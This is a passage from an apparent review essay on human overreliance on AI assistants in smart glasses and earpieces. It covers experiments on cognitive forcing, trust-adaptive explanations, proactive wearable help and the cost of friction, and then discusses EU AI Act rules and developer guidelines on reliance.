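AR can display an explanation on the object it concerns. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) presents software for the Meta Quest 3 headset that overlays red dots on the parts of the room an object detector is responding to. When the detector is set to find a can of beans, dots may also appear on a similar can of pet food. The dots give the wearer information about a particular case, and might prompt them to check the can before opening it.

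Six people with experience of AI tried an early version. Most liked seeing the dots on real objects, but most rejected the idea of adding written explanations. One said "the more text you put into it the more it gets cluttered", and others expected a language model to invent reasons. Seeing how the detector worked made some trust it more, but one trusted it less after finding that it responded to background objects.

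Another 16 people, again with experience of AI, compared the dots with flat, pre-recorded pictures that showed the same kind of explanation. They found the AR version more engaging but more work, and trusted the two about equally. Stanescu and colleagues didn't measure whether either version helped people accept correct detections and reject wrong ones. The participants' task was also to inspect the detector, whereas a shopper or cook would be trying to get something else done.

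### What a few words could carry

Paragraphs, links and documents don't fit in a small lens, and a wearer may not want to hear them read aloud. The table shows how each design might be shortened for glasses or an earpiece. These adaptations are inferred from the experiments above, none of which tested the shortened versions.

| Design | Possible short form | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "Edible: yellow, with ridges" | Persuades, but is too short to expose a contradiction |
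| Source | "From the station's website", with a link on the phone | The name may persuade people who never open the link |
| Evidence | An outline around the sign that the assistant read | Works only when the evidence is in view |
| Uncertainty | "Probably platform 4" | Useful only if such answers really are wrong more often |
| Declining | "Can't tell" | Leaves the wearer without help, sometimes at a bad moment |
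| Warmth | A friendly voice | May raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike |
| Separate verdicts | "Sign and timetable disagree" | The wearer may not know which to believe |

The last row follows a suggestion by Mishra and colleagues to show separate verdicts only when they conflict. This would avoid falsely reassuring people when the verdicts agree, but conflicts made no difference in their experiment. The message would probably have to include a next step, such as looking at the departure board.

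An assistant can decline to answer in two words, but an earpiece would have to say them aloud, because the wearer could take silence to mean that all is well. Spoken uncertainty also has to be brief. "Probably" is short enough, but if the assistant says it before every answer, it becomes a general warning that doesn't help the wearer decide which answers to trust.

Glasses may be better suited than phones to showing evidence. If the assistant reads a platform number from a sign, the display can outline the sign so the wearer can read it too. This would take less effort than opening a source did in Kim's experiment, and the wearer would see the evidence itself instead of another sentence about it. But the outline would help only with things the wearer can judge by looking, and people might follow it to the wrong sign, as they followed wrong cues in the search experiments. A fair test would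 include deliberate misreadings by the assistant and compare three groups, given either the answer alone, the answer with the sign outlined, or the answer with an explanation in words. It would also need some right answers, to show whether the outline helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or only made them more suspicious.

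## Trials of timing, effort and user control, and the rules now written

An assistant can delay its advice, or hold it back until the user has done something, without changing its content or wording. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before or while they receive advice, for example by asking them to decide first. Doctors already used checklists and pauses during diagnosis for this purpose. The theory is that people mostly follow a rule of thumb, such as "it's usually right", and examine a particular answer only when something interrupts the habit.

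### Deciding first, waiting or asking

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported an experiment that later researchers still build on. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

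Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of these forcing designs:

- They made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the picture.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to request it.

The table shows how people did on the first part of the task, finding the ingredient to remove.

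| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points, but people still did much worse when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI. On the full decision, which included the replacement, people followed the AI's wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so we don't know which works best.

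Forcing also didn't make people more accurate overall, because they rejected more good advice. The table's figures imply that, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with forcing. Discrimination between right and wrong advice therefore rose from about 8 points to 19, which is better than a disclaimer that makes people equally suspicious of all advice. But if people behaved the same way with a better AI, showing the advice immediately would produce more correct choices whenever the AI was right more than about 79% of the time.

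### What people thought of it, and who benefited

Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. This may be partly because people who trust an AI follow it more, whatever the design.

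Buçinca and colleagues then divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys thinking hard. In the half who enjoyed it more, forcing reduced overreliance on the first choice from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. On the full decision, only the first half improved significantly when the AI was wrong, so the researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between people. The evidence is thin, because both halves improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (21 and 17 points). Only the first half clearly trusted and liked forcing less.

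Most AI glasses on sale already resemble the third design, since the assistant waits for a question. But this doesn't ensure that the wearer thinks before asking. Participants could study the meal before clicking, whereas a wearer may ask about a plant without having tried to identify it.

### Forcing in longer tasks

Later researchers have tested cognitive forcing on work with more than one answer to check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered short quizzes about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

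The quiz group had the lowest rate of overreliance. The difference was significant compared with the group that imagined changes to the plan, but not compared with the group with no forcing. The headline finding that the quizzes "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore based on a comparison with another forcing design.

A second analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict even this. In it, the quiz group's odds of accurate feedback are less than half those of people without forcing. But it also puts the four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw results, and makes tasks with planted errors look easier than tasks without them. The simplest explanation is that wrong responses were coded as right ones. If so, the quizzes did help compared with no forcing, but someone would need to check the data to be sure.

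Forcing might also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) as evidence that it can make automation bias worse. In the 2024 experiment, people completed eight tasks, half of which contained statements invented by an AI. The designs had them read the source first, form their own response or work with highlighting. *Who Does What?* also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who can get so used to interruptions that they ignore them.

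### Adjusting help to the user's trust

If people get used to interruptions, an assistant could interrupt only when they are most likely to misjudge its advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants decided alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

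All the doctors therefore made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but this didn't eliminate overreliance. Doctors who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its wrong diagnosis in 26% of cases when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The adaptive assistant added reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Srinivasan and Thomason report that, at those moments, the supporting reasons reduced underreliance by 13–31% and the opposing reasons reduced overreliance by 10–23%. They repeated the experiment with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group.

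| Moments | Measure | Same help throughout | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust below 5 | Underreliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Trust above 8 | Overreliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Either | Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Showing the same kinds of reasons on every problem helped less and sometimes did harm. For example, doctors who always saw supporting reasons made less accurate diagnoses. People may read an occasional objection more carefully than one that appears every time.

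Making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice also improved their decisions when trust was high, but showing "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the advice did not help when trust was low. These participants had already made their first decision, so a wait before the advice gave them nothing new to consider.

Participants had to wait 15 seconds before deciding whenever the supporting reasons appeared, so some of the benefit may also have come from the pause. In addition, participants reported their trust after using different assistants, so the moments of high or low trust in each group may have involved different kinds of people or problems. A trial that randomised the help separately at each such moment would avoid this difference.

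High trust isn't a mistake if the assistant is very reliable, and showing people opposing reasons could then lead them to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason recognise this and suggest that assistants could respond to the mismatch between trust and reliability instead. A developer would then need to know how reliable the assistant is at the specific task, such as naming mushrooms.

The assistant also needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it. The researchers tried five ways to estimate this from earlier answers and outcomes, and the best had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. None scored above 0.5 at detecting moments of high or low trust. A method would score 0.5 if it found half of those moments and half of the moments it flagged were correct. These methods also used the correct answer to every problem, which a wearer's assistant usually won't have.

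### Help that offers itself

Wearable designers, by contrast, have mostly tried to reduce effort. *Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for AR headsets that suggests actions without being asked. It uses cameras and other sensors to determine what would be useful and whether to show it or say it. The wearer can reply with a small gesture instead of speaking.

The researchers began with a workshop for 12 people at Google, nine of whom wanted proactive help with repetitive activities. One wanted the assistant to learn to suggest music at the start of a bus ride. Another 40 people then gave 960 responses about what help they would want in everyday situations. In loud or crowded places, people preferred brief visual summaries to speech.

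Ten people tried the resulting prototype. They preferred it to an assistant they had to address aloud, and said it took less effort to use. These results don't show whether people would accept wrong suggestions.

In *Sensible Agent*, Lee and colleagues list formulating a question as the first step of using a conventional voice assistant, and their design removes that step. This saves effort, but it may also remove the moment when wearers notice what they are unsure about. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an extra click could slow people down at critical decisions. An assistant that needs only a nod instead makes an answer easier to accept but no easier to check. This hardly matters when the assistant suggests music on a bus, but it would matter if it suggested crossing the road.

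### Help that people put away

In *The Pen*, Tussa and Heredia (2026) tested a device that people wear behind the ear for a single task and then take off. It looks like a pen and contains a camera, microphone and speaker. Pressing it takes a photograph, and holding it down lets the wearer ask a question. It has no time limit, so the wearer decides when a session ends.

Six people used the device for reading or for working at a whiteboard, in sessions of 12 to 30 minutes. Taking it off clearly marked the end of a session for them, but putting it on didn't clearly mark the start, and one person thought the session began only on pressing the device. Participants felt more in control but were frustrated when a photograph took several attempts. They were uncomfortable using the device around other people. They also wanted more proactive help, which conflicts with the idea behind the design.

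Tussa and Heredia asked about control, concentration and social comfort, but not about reliance. Taking the device off might still affect reliance because it gives people time to practise without help. Someone who identifies birds with the device on Saturdays and without it on Sundays might keep skills that a constant user would lose. The Pen's users could have felt fully in control while accepting every answer, so a test would need to compare people's unaided skill and last for months.

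### When unrequested help becomes a burden

Proactive help can also make a task harder. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 34 finance professionals who valued a company with help from GPT-4o on a screen. The researchers used software to estimate two kinds of mental load from the conversations. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, and extraneous load from the way information arrives, for example in a long answer that mixes several topics.

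People who used more AI-generated content tended to produce better work, but those with more extraneous load produced worse work. Extraneous load was about three times as strongly associated with work quality as intrinsic load was. The strongest predictor of worse work was the AI switching to a different part of the task. Less experienced professionals gained more from the AI's content but also did worse when extraneous load was high.

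These are associations, so a confused conversation may be a sign that someone was already struggling. The researchers also inferred load from transcripts instead of measuring it. Using more AI content isn't necessarily overreliance, because much of it may have been right. But the finding about topic changes suggests a test for earpieces, in which an assistant would either interrupt a walking route with facts about a building or wait until the wearer arrived.

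Lepine and colleagues also review earlier work on timing, which suggests that help works better at natural breaks in a task than after a period of inactivity. A person who pauses may be reading or planning. Similarly, a pedestrian who stops at a junction may be checking a sign, and an assistant that spoke then would interrupt the check that could reveal its mistake.

| Work | People | Device | Main measures | Reported acceptance of wrong output |
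|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 199 | Screen | Accuracy, reliance, ratings | Yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 214 | Screen | Accuracy, reliance, workload | Yes |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | 20 or 30 per group | Screen | Accuracy, reliance, trust | Yes |
| Lepine and colleagues | 34 | Screen | Quality of work, estimated load | No |
| Lee and colleagues | 10 | AR headset | Effort, usability, preference | Not among the main results |
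| Tussa and Heredia | 6 | Ear-worn device | Control, concentration, comfort | No |

Zhang and colleagues came closest to filling the gap in the last two rows by putting reflective prompts in a headset, but they too measured understanding rather than resistance to errors.

### What friction costs

People buy glasses and earpieces partly for speed, and friction removes some of it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers designed most remedies for overreliance around separate decisions, not work that needs uninterrupted flow. Following directions on a bicycle needs that flow even more than writing does, because a 10-second pause after "turn left" would take the cyclist past the junction.

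A rough calculation shows when a pause is worthwhile. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and a pause reduces acceptance of its wrong answers from 64% to 48%, as forcing did in the meal experiment. Users would then avoid accepting a wrong answer in 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.8% of cases, or one in 125. If each pause lasts 30 seconds, preventing one mistake takes 125 × 30 = 3,750 seconds, or about an hour. With 10-second pauses, it takes about 21 minutes, if they work as well. That much waiting would be reasonable for decisions about taking medicine but excessive for choosing a café. The real burden would be greater, because people with forcing also rejected more correct answers.

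Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. Glasses might pause before making a purchase or answering a question about medicine, but not before naming a building. When there is no time to pause, designers could build in the check earlier, for example by having a cyclist review the route before setting off.

Choosing those moments by the user's trust would require more personal data. Wearers won't rate their trust after every direction, so the glasses would have to infer it from where the wearer looked, how long they hesitated and what they did next. Rosenberg's imagined sales pitch uses the same process for a different purpose, and the wearer can't tell which purpose a system serves. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that companies could use trust models to manipulate people, and recommend telling users when an assistant has one.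 Choosing moments by the stakes and the assistant's uncertainty would require less information about the wearer, but it would miss people who trust the assistant too much on minor matters.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act deals with overreliance most directly in Article 14, on human oversight. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The article's term for this is automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use it.

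Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring, education, policing and border control. An assistant that names plants or gives walking directions would not normally count, but one that an employer used to assess workers through their glasses could. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives these dates.

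The article focuses on awareness, which experiments suggest is weak protection by itself. Warnings helped in the tissue task but not in the essay experiments. A supplier that only added a sentence about automation bias to the manual would probably change little. Testing whether overseers reject wrong output would be more informative.

Article 5 is not limited to high-risk systems, so it can apply to consumer glasses, but it covers a narrower kind of harm. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour of a person". The technique must impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

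Rosenberg's virtual couple in the coffeehouse would be a plausible test case. They are deceptive and might change which car someone buys, but a court would still have to decide whether an unwise purchase counted as significant harm. An honest mistake, such as a wrong platform number, falls outside the ban.

Neither article mentions smart glasses or earpieces. The Act's introductory text comes closer, giving virtual reality as an example of a technology that could make subliminal manipulation easier by controlling what a person perceives. That reasoning also applies to headsets that show the room through cameras, but much less to a voice in one ear.

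### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have also written rules for how their models should behave. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic lists "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude" as an aim. The company accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for computer code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Anthropic also wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI deserves it, which is close to what researchers mean by trust calibration.

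OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, deals more with steering and emotional dependence. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI tells the assistant never to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", to support people's real-world relationships and not to encourage emotional reliance on itself. Rules on honesty and expressing uncertainty only indirectly address a different problem, that of a traveller who accepts a wrong platform number without checking it.

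Both documents cover model output and behavior in general, and neither sets rules for output shown in a lens or played through an earpiece. Each applies only to the models of the company that published it. Google's glasses use Gemini and Meta's use Meta AI, so neither document directly protects their wearers.

There is little evidence that any of these rules changes how much people rely on AI. Article 14's duties have not begun, so enforcement can't have had an effect yet. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed took place in December 2025, before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show its effect. To measure that effect, a company could randomly assign users to models trained with and without the passages on reliance, plant the same errors in both models' answers, and count how many each group accepted.
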